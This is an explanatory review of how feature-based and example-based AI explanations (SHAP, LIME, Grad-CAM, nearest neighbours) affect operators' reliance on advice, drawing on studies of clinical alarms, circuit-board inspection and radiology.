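# Matching AI Explanations to the Operators Who Act on Them

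## What operators decide and what an explanation adds

Many AI systems advise a person who then makes the decision. For example, a hospital program may estimate which patients are getting worse, a camera on a production line may flag a part as faulty, or a monitoring tool may propose blocking something an AI agent is about to do. The operator is the person who must accept, change, reject or escalate the system's output. The advice is the output for one case, which may be a label, score, alarm or proposed action. Developers often attach an explanation of why the system produced this output, and the research field that develops such explanations is called explainable AI. Only experiments can show whether operators decide better with an explanation than with the same advice alone (unexplained advice), and the results so far are mixed.

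### One alarm on a ward

Clinical deterioration is an acute worsening that sharply raises a patient's short-term risk of death or serious harm. It affects up to 5% of hospital patients, according to *Comparison of Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches for Predicting Clinical Deterioration*. To catch it early, hospitals calculate warning scores from patient records. When a score crosses a threshold, a nurse or doctor gets an alarm and has roughly three options: treat now, wait and check again in an hour, or escalate by calling a senior doctor or a rapid response team. The absence of an alarm also guides their decisions. At the hospital in *Dynamic early warning scores for predicting clinical deterioration*, ward nurses and coordinators can de-escalate an out-of-hours alert, and nurses can also request a medical review when the score has stayed below the threshold.

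One such system is CONCERN, which two Mass General Brigham hospitals in the United States introduced in 2020. It estimates risk from how nurses document their patients. Schwartz, George and colleagues (2022) interviewed 17 clinicians who worked with it for *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems*. Clinicians see a green, yellow or red circle beside each patient's name. Clicking it opens a dashboard that shows the five kinds of input behind the score, the weight of each for that patient, the notes used to calculate the score and a trend line.

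An operator needs to know whether this alarm is right about this patient and what should happen in the next few minutes. A developer wants to know whether the model has learned something spurious and how to fix it. An auditor asks how the model behaves across thousands of patients, for instance whether it misses more cases in one group than in another. The patient wants to know what is wrong and why the treatment has changed. These needs differ enough that *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (Sheng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) limited its review of 43 papers to systems for health professionals. It excluded systems for patients, AI developers and biomedical researchers because the design objectives were too different.

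### Four kinds of explanation

An invented model illustrates the differences. It uses two warning signs: fast breathing and high lactate (a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen). It gives a score between 0 and 1, and an alarm sounds when the score is above 0.50.

| High lactate | Fast breathing | Score | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.20 | no |
| yes | no | 0.45 | no |
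| no | yes | 0.35 | no |
| yes | yes | 0.72 | yes |

The patient in question has both signs, so the score is 0.72 and the alarm sounds. The nurse could see any of four kinds of explanation with it:

- A feature-based explanation shows how much each input, or each region of an image, contributed to the output. Here it might be two bars, a longer one for lactate and a shorter one for breathing.
- An example-based explanation shows past or typical cases that the system treats as similar to the present one. The nurse might see three earlier patients with both signs, and what happened to each.
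- A counterfactual explanation states a change to the input that would have produced a different output. With normal breathing, this patient would have scored 0.45 and no alarm would have sounded.
- A written explanation is a prose justification or reasoning trace that a language model produces. It might link the two signs to a possible infection and recommend a medical review.

All four, as described here, are local explanations, meaning that they explain one output. A global explanation describes how the system behaves in general, for instance that lactate matters more than breathing rate across all patients. This is useful to developers and auditors, but less so to a nurse at the bedside, because a ranking over all patients doesn't explain why this patient's alarm went off. Much of the medical literature still offers global rankings. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome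 Prediction*, a review of models for intensive care patients with sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), found that 64 studies used some method of explanation. Most of these ranked features over the whole model, and few connected the result to a risk threshold, a treatment decision or what clinicians did.

The invented model is readable by design. Its four rows are the whole model, so anyone can check an explanation against them. Short rule lists and simple points scores can be checked in the same way. Most modern systems have far too many inputs and internal steps for that, so developers compute an explanation after the fact (post hoc), using a second procedure that approximates what the model did. The approximation can be poor. An explanation's faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what really produced the output.

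Two post hoc methods can also give different explanations for the same output. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, showed 14 intensive care doctors and nurses in Australia a case in which the model had correctly predicted deterioration. One method's top factor was the vital sign that later triggered the ward's alarm, but none of the other method's three factors matched it. The clinicians were not much troubled by such discrepancies as long as the prediction was accurate. That is sensible when the alarm is known to be right, but a nurse on a real shift doesn't yet know whether it is.

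### Reliance and accuracy

Overreliance means following wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance avoids both. A nurse overrelies by calling the emergency team for a stable patient because the circle turned red, or by following a green circle while the patient gets worse.

Researchers measure reliance in more than one way. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments. Ten compare only the final decision with the advice and the truth. Another ten look at cases where the person's first judgement differed from the advice, because a nurse who had already decided to call the doctor did not rely on the alarm. This second measure is more informative, but it requires people to commit to an answer before they see the advice, as they did in 20 of the 22 experiments. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023),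 in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, point out that many real decisions include no such step. A ward alarm, for example, is often the reason someone looks at the patient in the first place.

Schoeffer and colleagues also set out how reliance turns into accuracy. A final decision is correct when the operator follows right advice or overrides wrong advice. Let p be the share of advice that is right, a the operator's accuracy when the advice is right, and b the operator's accuracy when it is wrong. Then:

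final accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × b

For a yes-or-no decision, a is the share of right advice the operator follows, and b is the share of wrong advice the operator rejects. With more than two options, b can be lower than that share, because a doctor may reject a wrong recommendation and still pick a bad treatment.

Now suppose, with invented numbers, that the advice is right in 800 of 1,000 cases, and that an explanation makes it more convincing.

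| | Unexplained advice | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| a (accuracy when advice is right) | 80% | 92% |
| b (accuracy when advice is wrong) | 50% | 35% |
| Right advice rejected | 160 cases | 64 cases |
| Wrong advice followed | 100 cases | 130 cases |
| Final accuracy | 74.0% | 80.6% |

The explanation raises accuracy by 6.6 points, so a paper could fairly report that it helped. But it also makes operators worse at catching the system's mistakes, which is usually the reason for having an operator. Following all the advice without reading it would give 80% accuracy, so operators who see the explanation add almost nothing to the system's own performance. The formula also treats all errors alike. The explanation prevents 96 rejections of right advice but causes operators to follow wrong advice 30 more times, so it does net harm if following wrong advice is more than 3.2 times as harmful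 as rejecting right advice.

The same effect appears if an explanation merely makes operators more compliant. If they follow 10 percentage points more of all advice, right and wrong alike, a rises by 10 points, b falls by 10, and accuracy changes by (2p − 1) × 10 points. At p = 0.80, accuracy rises by 6 points even though operators are no better at telling good advice from bad.

The sign of that change depends on p, which depends on which cases are counted. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients will deteriorate, and a model flags 40 of those 50 along with 95 of the others. It is right about 895 patients, so p is about 0.90. But only 40 of its 135 alarms are right, so p among the alarms is about 0.30, and 10 points of extra compliance with them lowers accuracy on the flagged patients by about 4 points. *Comparison of Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches for Predicting Clinical Deterioration* notes that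 high false positive rates persist even in machine-learning scores, so the example is realistic in kind. A hospital may still accept the lower accuracy, because an unnecessary visit to a bedside does much less harm than a missed emergency.

Schoeffer and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which average accuracy hides a difference in how operators use advice. The system is right 70% of the time, and operators who follow half of its advice at random are 50% accurate. With one explanation, operators follow only 30% of the advice, all of it correct. With another, they follow 90% and reject only correct advice. Both groups are 60% accurate, but the first rejects all the wrong advice and the second rejects none of it, so b in the formula is 100% for the first group and zero for the second. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) similarly distinguishes between losses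 caused by following advice too often or too rarely and losses caused by failing to tell cases apart.

The experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) gave people AI advice either as one combined recommendation or broken down into parts, with or without a plain-language explanation. Explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points for combined advice and by 3.8 points for advice broken into parts. When the advice was wrong, participants correctly overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. The gain in appropriate reliance is real but small, and the paper warns against reading it as a better ability to tell right advice from wrong.

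### Three ways to help someone act

An explanation can raise b only if it gives the operator information they can use. It could help them verify the advice, show that the case is beyond what the system can handle, or suggest what to do next.

Verification means checking the advice against evidence that the operator can see or already knows. According to *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), whether explanations improve decisions depends mainly on whether they allow this check, and their record is generally poor because they seldom do. If the explanation points to fast breathing, the nurse can count breaths for a minute. CONCERN's inputs include how often nurses write notes and take vital signs, so a doctor who opens the dashboard learns that the nurses are worried and can ask them about it. A nurse who opens it mostly sees the effect of their own behaviour. One nurse in Schwartz and colleagues'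 interviews said that a red score could serve as evidence when arguing for an intervention. The score may well persuade a doctor, but it adds little independent evidence to the nurse's own judgement.

A system is unreliable when its inputs are faulty or the case is unlike those it learned from. If a loose sensor reports 40 breaths a minute for a patient who is breathing calmly, an explanation that names breathing rate directs the nurse to the faulty reading. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* notes that clinicians may be able to use explanations this way to judge whether a model is responding to plausible physiology or to an artefact. Unfamiliar cases are harder to detect, because a two-bar explanation looks just as clear when the model was not trained on the patient's condition.

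Brankovic, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2022) write in *Explainable machine learning for real-time deterioration alert prediction to guide pre-emptive treatment* that the main contributing factors behind their alarm can guide the choice of intervention. But lactate contributed to the score because it tends to accompany deterioration, and its contribution alone does not show that lowering it would make the patient safer. Schwartz and colleagues found that clinicians differ on whether they want a recommended action. Many alarms lead to no new action. In a study cited in *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, 180 nurses and 107 doctors and other providers assessed 362 sepsis alerts, and 30% of the nurses and 9% of the providers reported a change in the patient's management.

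### Trust and satisfaction are other outcomes

Asking people whether they like an explanation is much easier than finding out whether they decide better with it. Trust is an attitude towards a system as a whole, while reliance is what a person does with a piece of advice. Schoeffer and colleagues stress that neither guarantees the other. For example, a nurse short of time may follow an alarm that they doubt. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's stated reliance on an AI system correlated only moderately with how often they followed its advice (r = 0.425, which accounts for about 18% of the variation). People who used the underlying evidence tended to report relying on the system less, and people who used its explanations tended to report relying on it more. If that pattern holds elsewhere, a hospital that picks the explanation with the best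 trust ratings could discourage staff from checking the evidence.

*Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust* (Alam and Mueller, 2021) describes a study in which 80 students played patients of a simulated diagnostic system that first settled on irritable bowel syndrome and weeks later switched to coeliac disease. Local explanations made the students more satisfied around the time of the switch. A global tutorial at the start did not make them more satisfied, but it improved their later ratings of how well they understood the system. These findings are useful about patients, but the students had no diagnosis to accept or reject, so the study does not show what a doctor would have done with the same screens.

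Hard clinical outcomes alone do not show what an explanation adds either. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* describes a later randomised trial of CONCERN, but that trial compared the whole system with usual care. Measuring what the dashboard's reasons contribute would require giving some wards only the coloured circle.

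## Feature-based explanations

When the inputs are measurements, a feature-based explanation is usually a bar chart, like the two bars for the patient alarm. When the input is an image, the operator sees a coloured overlay called a heatmap or saliency map. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations, and 37 of them used feature-based explanations. The best-known methods are Grad-CAM, which appeared in 20 studies, SHAP (nine) and LIME (six).

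### SHAP

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) comes from game theory. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way for players who earn something together to divide it. The players join one at a time, in every possible order, and each receives the average amount by which the total rises when they join. In SHAP the inputs are the players and the model's score is the total. For input i, out of a set N of n inputs, the contribution is:

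φᵢ = Σ over all S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

S is a group of inputs added before input i, and v(S) is the score when the model is given only those inputs. The factorials give the share of orders in which exactly that group comes before i.

The invented patient alarm has two inputs, which can be ordered in only two ways. The starting point is a patient with neither sign, who scores 0.20.

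| Order | Lactate adds | Breathing adds |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate joins first | 0.45 − 0.20 = 0.25 | 0.72 − 0.45 = 0.27 |
| Breathing joins first | 0.72 − 0.35 = 0.37 | 0.35 − 0.20 = 0.15 |
| Average | 0.31 | 0.21 |

The two contributions sum to 0.52, exactly the gap between this patient's score and the starting point (0.72 − 0.20). The contributions sum to this gap for any model, and this property is the method's main attraction.

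The bars are still easy to misread as the amount the score would fall if a sign were normal. In this model, the two signs together add 0.12 more than their separate effects combined, and SHAP assigns half of that extra to each. If lactate were normal, the score would fall by 0.37, from 0.72 to 0.35, although the lactate bar shows 0.31.

The bars also depend on the starting point. A developer could instead start from the average patient on a ward where all four combinations of signs are equally common. That patient scores 0.43, and the same calculation gives 0.17 for lactate and 0.12 for breathing. The bars shrink by nearly half, although the model, the patient and the alarm are the same. A nurse needs to know the starting point to interpret the size of a bar.

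The amount of calculation also grows quickly with the number of inputs. Two inputs form four groups, but 30 form more than a billion, so software usually estimates the values from a sample of groups or uses shortcuts designed for a particular kind of model.

### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) approximates the model around one case with a second model that is simple enough to read. This second model is called a local surrogate. The procedure has five steps:

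1. Make many altered copies of the case, for example by changing measurements or blanking out patches of an image.
2. Run the original model on every copy and record the scores.
3. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the more the copy resembles the original case.
4. Fit the surrogate, usually a weighted sum of a few inputs, to these scores.
5. Show the surrogate's coefficients as the contributions.

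LIME searches for the surrogate g that minimises Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g), where f is the original model, z is a copy, π(z) is the copy's weight and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity.

The patient alarm case has only four possible versions. If the original has a weight of 1, a copy without one of the signs has 0.5, and a copy without either has 0.25, the best surrogate is 0.147 + 0.33 × lactate + 0.23 × breathing, where each sign counts as 1 if present. It gives this patient 0.707, which is close to the true score of 0.72.

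With equal weights for all four versions, the coefficients are 0.31 and 0.21, the same as SHAP's. If each missing sign cuts the weight to a tenth, the coefficients rise to 0.36 and 0.26. The developer has to choose how quickly the weights fall, and there is no single correct choice.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) makes heatmaps for convolutional neural networks, a common kind of image model. Such a network turns an image into a stack of coarse grids, each with high values where the network has detected a particular pattern. To explain a high score for "lesion" on an X-ray, Grad-CAM does the following:

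1. Take the grids from the network's last convolutional layer.
2. For every cell, calculate the gradient, which is how fast the lesion score would rise if that cell's value rose slightly.
3. Average the gradients across each grid, so that each grid has a single weight.
4. Multiply each grid by its weight, add the grids together and set negative values to zero.
5. Stretch the result to the size of the image and colour it.

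The value of the heatmap at cell (i, j) is max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j)), where Aₖ is grid k and αₖ is its average gradient. For an image 224 pixels wide, the last grids often have only 7 by 7 cells, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels and the coloured areas look like soft blobs.

The averaging in step 3 can lose important information. If a grid has the value 3 in two cells, with a gradient of +1 in the first and −1 in the second, the gradients average to zero. The grid then disappears from the heatmap even though the first cell raised the score. According to *Digital pathology of the living brain*, averaging substantially dilutes the signal from compact structures that occupy less than 1% of the brain's volume. A variant called HiResCAM avoids this by multiplying each cell by its own gradient.

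*Explainable AI in Healthcare* describes simpler saliency maps that use the gradient for each pixel of the image. Bright pixels are those where a small change would affect the model's output most. SmoothGrad reduces the noise in these maps by averaging the maps from many copies of the image, each with random noise added.

### What a contribution does not mean

All these numbers and colours describe how the model reached its output. A lactate bar of 0.31 is not evidence that lactate caused the illness or that lowering lactate would help. Similarly, note-writing feeds into CONCERN's score. If frequent notes raise a patient's score, nurses could lower it by writing fewer notes without improving the patient's condition.

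The bars do not show whether the alarm is right either, since they sum to 0.52 whether or not the patient is deteriorating. Similarly, a red patch on an X-ray marks a region that raised the lesion score, but there may be no lesion there. These explanations give the operator a place to look, which is useful if looking there can settle whether the advice is right.

### Circuit boards and chest X-rays

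*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) provides some of the best evidence for heatmaps. It reports two preregistered experiments in which task experts were randomly assigned to see either the system's score alone or the same score with a heatmap, so the difference between the groups isolates the effect of adding the heatmap.

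The first experiment took place at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland. Forty-eight workers, with almost 14 years' experience on average, each inspected 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of them defective. They had 35 minutes, or about ten seconds per image. The system gave each image a quality score from 0 to 100. Workers knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the system could be wrong. Both groups also saw a reference image of a faultless board. The heatmap marked places where the board seemed to differ from a faultless one.

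In the second experiment, 113 radiologists in the United States looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which contained at least one. They worked online and could zoom in on the images. The first experiment produced 9,600 assessments and the second produced 5,650.

The main measure was balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faulty items people catch and the share of sound items they pass. This keeps the many sound items from outweighing the few faulty ones.

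| | Workers, score only | Workers, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Right advice followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong advice overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

In the factory, workers with heatmaps followed more of the right advice and rejected more of the wrong advice than workers without them. Among workers with heatmaps, 73.1% had a higher balanced accuracy than the system alone, which scored 95.6%. Both groups took about five seconds per image.

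The radiologists, by contrast, improved only on clean X-rays. They found 90.4% of the lesions with or without heatmaps, compared with the system's 71.4%. The published figures imply that they reported lesions on about 32% of clean X-rays without heatmaps and about 23% with them. The heatmaps made radiologists more likely to accept correct advice, but radiologists who saw them also overruled less of the wrong advice. Senoner and colleagues report no significance test for the drop in overruling.

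Both results on wrong advice rest on very few images. The accuracy figures for the two systems imply that each made five mistakes: two misses and three false alarms. On average, workers overruled 4.3 of the five without heatmaps and 4.8 with them, while radiologists overruled 2.9 without heatmaps and 2.5 with them. The difference among workers is statistically significant, but a system that made other mistakes might have produced a different result.

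Both groups of radiologists had lower plain accuracy (about 71% and 79%) than the score alone (90%). Senoner and colleagues say the radiologists were cautious because missing a lesion is more serious than reporting one that is not there.

The paper does not explain why heatmaps helped only the factory workers to catch mistakes. The workers may have found the advice easier to verify. A worker can compare the spot marked by the heatmap with the same spot on the faultless board and see whether a component is missing. A radiologist has no picture of the same patient's chest without a lesion. The marked area may contain a faint shadow that could be a lesion or a blood vessel, and the heatmap does not help the radiologist decide which.

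Another test in the same paper fits this interpretation. Online workers with no background in quality control did the circuit board task, and heatmaps raised their balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, nearly as much as the factory workers' 7.7, which suggests that comparing two pictures takes little training. However, the factory and X-ray tasks also differed in other ways, and the experiments cannot separate these causes. The factory system was more accurate (95.6% against 82.2%), and its heatmap marked deviations from a faultless product, whereas the X-ray heatmap marked regions that influenced the model's prediction.

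### Brain scans and mammograms

Jin, Fatehi and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, tested heatmaps on a harder medical judgement. Thirty-five neurosurgeons, including trainees, each read up to 25 MRI scans and decided whether the brain tumour in each scan was a glioblastoma (the most aggressive grade) or a lower-grade tumour. They first answered alone, then saw the system's prediction and could change their answer, then saw a SmoothGrad heatmap and could change it again.

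The surgeons' average accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with the system's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and the heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant (p = 0.35), and the system alone scored 88.0%. After seeing the prediction, surgeons changed 44 of 759 answers, always to agree with the system. After seeing the heatmap, they changed 13, nine correctly and four incorrectly.

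The system was wrong in 89 of the 759 readings. Surgeons answered 50 of these correctly on their own, 42 after seeing the prediction and 43 after seeing the heatmap. The prediction therefore reduced the number of correct answers by eight, and the heatmap raised it by only one.

Before the study, Jin and colleagues had compared 16 heatmap methods and chosen the one that most faithfully reflected the model's decisions, so a poor choice of method probably doesn't explain the result. They attribute it to the heatmaps showing surgeons where the important regions were, but not what feature the model had found there or why it mattered. One surgeon wondered whether a coloured patch marked dead tissue inside the tumour, but dead tissue elsewhere had no colour on it. The order of the steps may also have reduced the heatmap's effect, because surgeons had already answered twice before seeing it and may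 have been reluctant to change their minds.

This study also shows why counts of positive results should be interpreted carefully. Ud Din and colleagues classify 23 of 34 studies as evidence that explanations improved clinical decisions, and one of their examples is the neurosurgeons' rise from 82.5% to 88.5%. But 5.2 of those 6 points came from the prediction, before anyone saw a heatmap. Ud Din and colleagues acknowledge this elsewhere in the review and conclude that heatmaps rarely improve diagnostic accuracy in well-controlled studies. They rate only eight of the 51 studies as having a low risk of bias. In one of those eight, a hospital deployment, emergency doctors did not change their diagnoses after seeing Grad-CAM heatmaps.

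*The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) looked more directly at overreliance. The researchers asked 92 radiologists to score each breast in 15 mammograms for suspicion of cancer. They invented the AI's suggestions and deliberately made eight of the 30 wrong. Radiologists were right 78% of the time when the advice was right and 28% when it was wrong.

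Some of the 92 participants saw one of three displays: advice alone, advice with a heatmap, or advice with a heatmap and a bar chart of case attributes such as the density and margin of a mass. The three groups did not differ significantly in their errors. Radiologists opened the heatmap in 83% of the cases where it was available, so lack of interest does not explain why it made no significant difference. They looked at the bar chart for more than two seconds in only 9% of cases.

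A senior radiologist drew these heatmaps by hand, so the experiment tests the display rather than any particular algorithm. The comparison also used only part of the sample, so it could more easily have missed a modest effect. But radiologists were wrong so often after wrong advice that a strong protective effect from the heatmaps should have been visible.

Explanations can change attitudes without changing decisions. In *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust*, Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues (2024) gave 20 Dutch radiologists advice on lung nodules, small spots that may be cancerous. Half also saw each nodule's size, solidity, margin and location as the reasons for the advice. Trust fell in this group, possibly because the features did not always seem to support the predicted risk, but both groups changed their assessments about equally often.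 By contrast, the ten radiologists in *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* were more willing to adopt a simulated system when it showed feature contributions. The two other kinds of explanation tested also made them more willing.

### When the highlight is in the wrong place

A heatmap can also make people miss faults they would otherwise have found. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2023) simulated inspection in a chocolate factory. Participants looked for faulty bars in images of chocolate moulds. They always knew whether the system had classified the mould as faulty, and in half of the experiment they also saw a box around the supposed fault. The researchers placed the boxes by hand to control when the system and its explanation were wrong.

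The boxes made people faster. They reduced errors when they marked a real fault, but increased errors when the system correctly classified the mould as faulty but marked an intact bar. Eye tracking showed that in those cases participants spent less time searching the rest of the mould and looked at the real fault less often, although individuals differed widely.

In this case the advice was right but the explanation was wrong. An operator who checks the marked bar and finds it intact may reasonably conclude that the alarm is false and reject correct advice. Without the box, they would have had to search the whole mould. An intact bar shows only that the explanation is wrong, so the operator also has to look elsewhere to check the advice.

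Müller and colleagues connect this to three decades of research on visual cues. In a 2004 mammography study, marks on healthy tissue led readers to declare patients free of cancer when the cancer was elsewhere in the image. In a 1993 study of tumour detection, complete circles helped readers find tumours inside the marked area more than broken circles did, but made them worse at finding tumours outside it. The most effective cues tend to carry the greatest risk of such misses.

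When the system misses a fault, it will probably highlight nothing, so the operator has no particular place to look.

### Failures that an operator cannot see

A heatmap can highlight the wrong part of an image because the model relied on that part, or because the heatmap misrepresents what the model did. The two cases look the same on the screen, but an operator should doubt the model's advice in the first case and not necessarily in the second.

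Some heatmaps are unfaithful because of how they are computed. *Explainability of deep neural networks for MRI analysis of brain tumors* notes that simple gradient maps are noisy and saturate. When a score is close to its maximum, a small change in an important input barely moves it, so the gradient is near zero and the map leaves that input dark. Another method, guided backpropagation, does not produce distinct maps for different classes, so a doctor could see much the same picture as the explanation for "tumour" and for "no tumour".

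Developers can test for some of these failures, but a nurse or inspector can't run the tests in the middle of a shift. Developers can replace the model's trained weights with random numbers and draw the map again. If the map hardly changes, it reflects the outlines in the image and not what the model learned. They can also blank out the highlighted region and see whether the score falls as much as the map implies.

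Comparing a heatmap with an expert's markings tests whether it highlights the regions the expert considers relevant. *Saliency Map and Deep Learning in Binary Classification of Brain Tumours* cites an evaluation in which every saliency method tested on chest X-rays did significantly worse than a human benchmark. That is a serious problem for a radiologist who wants to find the lesion, but it does not prove that the maps were unfaithful, because the models may have been using the wrong regions.

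Attributions can also be unstable. LIME usually creates its altered copies at random, so two runs on the same patient can produce different bars. Small design decisions can also change the bars. Suppose the patient alarm used the average of two breathing sensors that always agree. SHAP would split the breathing contribution of 0.21 into two bars of 0.105. Breathing would look like a minor factor beside lactate, although every patient's score would be unchanged.

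Different methods can disagree about the same output, as the intensive care clinicians in the previous section saw. Müller and colleagues write that heatmaps from different methods can be "strikingly different" for the same image model. But Senoner and colleagues got similar heatmaps when they tried two other algorithms on their chest X-rays. Agreement is reassuring but does not prove that the maps are faithful, since similar methods can share the same weakness. An operator normally sees only one map and cannot tell whether another method would have produced a different one.

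Heatmaps are also poor at revealing shortcuts, which are features that predict the right answer in the training data for the wrong reason. If a model relies on a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray, a faithful heatmap should colour the corner, and a radiologist may notice. But if a model has learned to recognise collapsed lungs by the tube that doctors insert to treat them, the shortcut is harder to spot. The tube lies close to the collapsed lung, so the heatmap colours a medically sensible area and the radiologist sees what looks like a good reason. The model may still miss untreated patients, who most need attention. Heatmaps also can't point to a shortcut based on overall brightness or the type of scanner, because it has no location in the image.

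### When heatmaps help

Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps. Some found benefits, but many found no effect or even harm. Benefits were more common when the task was about the AI system, such as predicting its output or detecting a bias, than when people had to judge the image itself.

The maps usually helped with tasks about the system only when the system was wrong, and with tasks about the image only when the system was right. A developer looking for flaws has the first kind of task, and most operators have the second. A heatmap therefore mostly makes operators more likely to accept good advice, as it did for the radiologists in Senoner and colleagues' experiment. The factory workers are an exception.

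Müller found that the choice of heatmap method and how the heatmap was displayed had surprisingly little influence on the results. Technical measures of heatmap quality also tend not to match the results of user studies. A hospital whose radiologists gain nothing from Grad-CAM therefore has little reason to expect a technically better heatmap to help them.

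## Example-based explanations

The factory workers in the previous section could compare a marked spot with a picture of a faultless board, but the radiologists had no such picture for their patients. An example-based explanation supplies cases for comparison, usually with their known outcomes.

### How the software picks the examples

Most of the systems in this section show nearest neighbours. At each internal layer, a neural network turns its input into a list of numbers, called a representation, and two cases with similar lists are similar as far as the model is concerned. The developer chooses a layer, runs every training case through the network and stores the lists. For a new case x, the software then calculates the distance to each stored case c:

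d(x, c) = √ Σⱼ [gⱼ(x) − gⱼ(c)]²

Here gⱼ is the jth number in the list. The operator sees the k cases with the smallest distances, where k is often between two and five. Some systems skip the network and measure distance on the inputs themselves.

A prototype is a typical member of a class. A developer could sort the pneumonia X-rays in the training data into groups and keep the most central image from each. The same few images would then accompany every pneumonia prediction. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) combines prototypes with nearest neighbours by choosing neighbours that are also typical of their class. Non-experts who saw these neighbours were better at spotting wrong predictions than those who saw plain nearest neighbours, and they took 12.9 seconds per judgement instead of 15.7. Their trust and satisfaction did not differ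 significantly.

Influence methods rank training cases by how much each one changed the output. In principle, the developer deletes one case, retrains the model and sees how much the new patient's score changes. If the score drops from 0.72 to 0.70 without a certain earlier patient, that patient's influence is +0.02. Retraining for every case would take far too long, so influence functions estimate the change mathematically. Even so, *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (2021) notes that producing influential examples quickly is difficult in practice. An influential case also may not resemble the new patient, because an unusual or mislabelled case can change the score more than a typical one. The ranking is therefore more useful to a developer looking for bad data than to a nurse.

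### Five earlier patients

The hypothetical patient alarm records only whether each sign is present, so it cannot rank past patients who had both signs. Suppose the hospital ranks them by how close their underlying measurements are to the present patient's, which are 28 breaths a minute and a lactate of 4.0 mmol/L. Among past patients, the standard deviation (a measure of spread) is 4 breaths a minute for breathing rate and 1.0 mmol/L for lactate. The software divides each difference by the standard deviation for that measurement, so that neither measurement dominates because of its units. Patient A differs from the present patient by 1 breath a minute and 0.2 mmol/L, so the distance is √[(1/4)² + (0.2/1.0)²] = 0.32.

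| Past patient | Breaths per minute | Lactate (mmol/L) | Distance | Deteriorated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 29 | 4.2 | 0.32 | yes |
| B | 26 | 4.1 | 0.51 | no |
| C | 30 | 3.6 | 0.64 | yes |
| D | 31 | 4.6 | 0.96 | yes |
| E | 24 | 3.2 | 1.28 | no |

Three of the five patients deteriorated, or 60%, compared with the alarm's score of 0.72. Five patients are far too few for a nurse to conclude from this difference that the score is too high. If 72% of such patients really deteriorate, a group of five will contain three or fewer deteriorations about 43% of the time. Three out of five is compatible with any true rate from roughly 15% to 95%. The percentage also depends on how the software counts. If it weights each patient by one divided by the distance, so that closer patients count for more, the result is 68%.

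The nurse learns more from the individual patients than from the percentage. Patient B looked much like the present patient and stayed stable. If B's record shows a seizure shortly before the measurements, that could explain the high lactate and fast breathing, and the nurse can check whether the present patient has had one too. The two bars in the feature-based explanation gave the nurse nothing new to check, because they showed only signs the nurse already knew about.

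### What similar cases let an operator do

Clinicians already reason from earlier cases, so example-based explanations take them little training to read. *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability* tested such explanations with 14 physicians and a network that sorts single heartbeats from an electrocardiogram (ECG) into normal beats and three kinds of abnormal ones. The physicians thought aloud while using two displays. With a display of feature importance, they often came to accept wrong predictions, abandoning their first assessment and searching the trace for something to justify the model's answer. With a display of nearest neighbours, they could work out why the model was uncertain between two classes, because they could name the clinical difference between the neighbours from each class.

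Neighbours may disagree because the case is ambiguous, so that physicians would disagree about it too, or because the model has grouped beats that a physician would never confuse. The ECG physicians could often tell which by looking at the beats. A score of 0.60 alone doesn't distinguish between the two causes.

Neighbours can also show that the training data contained nothing like the present case. But a search for the five nearest patients always returns five, even if the closest is very different, so the nurse needs to see the distances or enough of each case to notice the mismatch. In the ECG data, the network classified 98.3% of all test beats correctly but only 70.4% of fusion beats, a rare type that made up 0.8% of the data. If the five neighbours look nothing like the beat on the screen, the physician has a good reason to set the prediction aside.

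### How the selection can mislead

Suppose the alarm showed only past patients whose outcomes support it. The nurse would see A, C and D, all of whom deteriorated, but not B and E. The software could find such patients for almost any alarm, right or wrong, because a large hospital will almost always have a past patient who looked similar and got worse.

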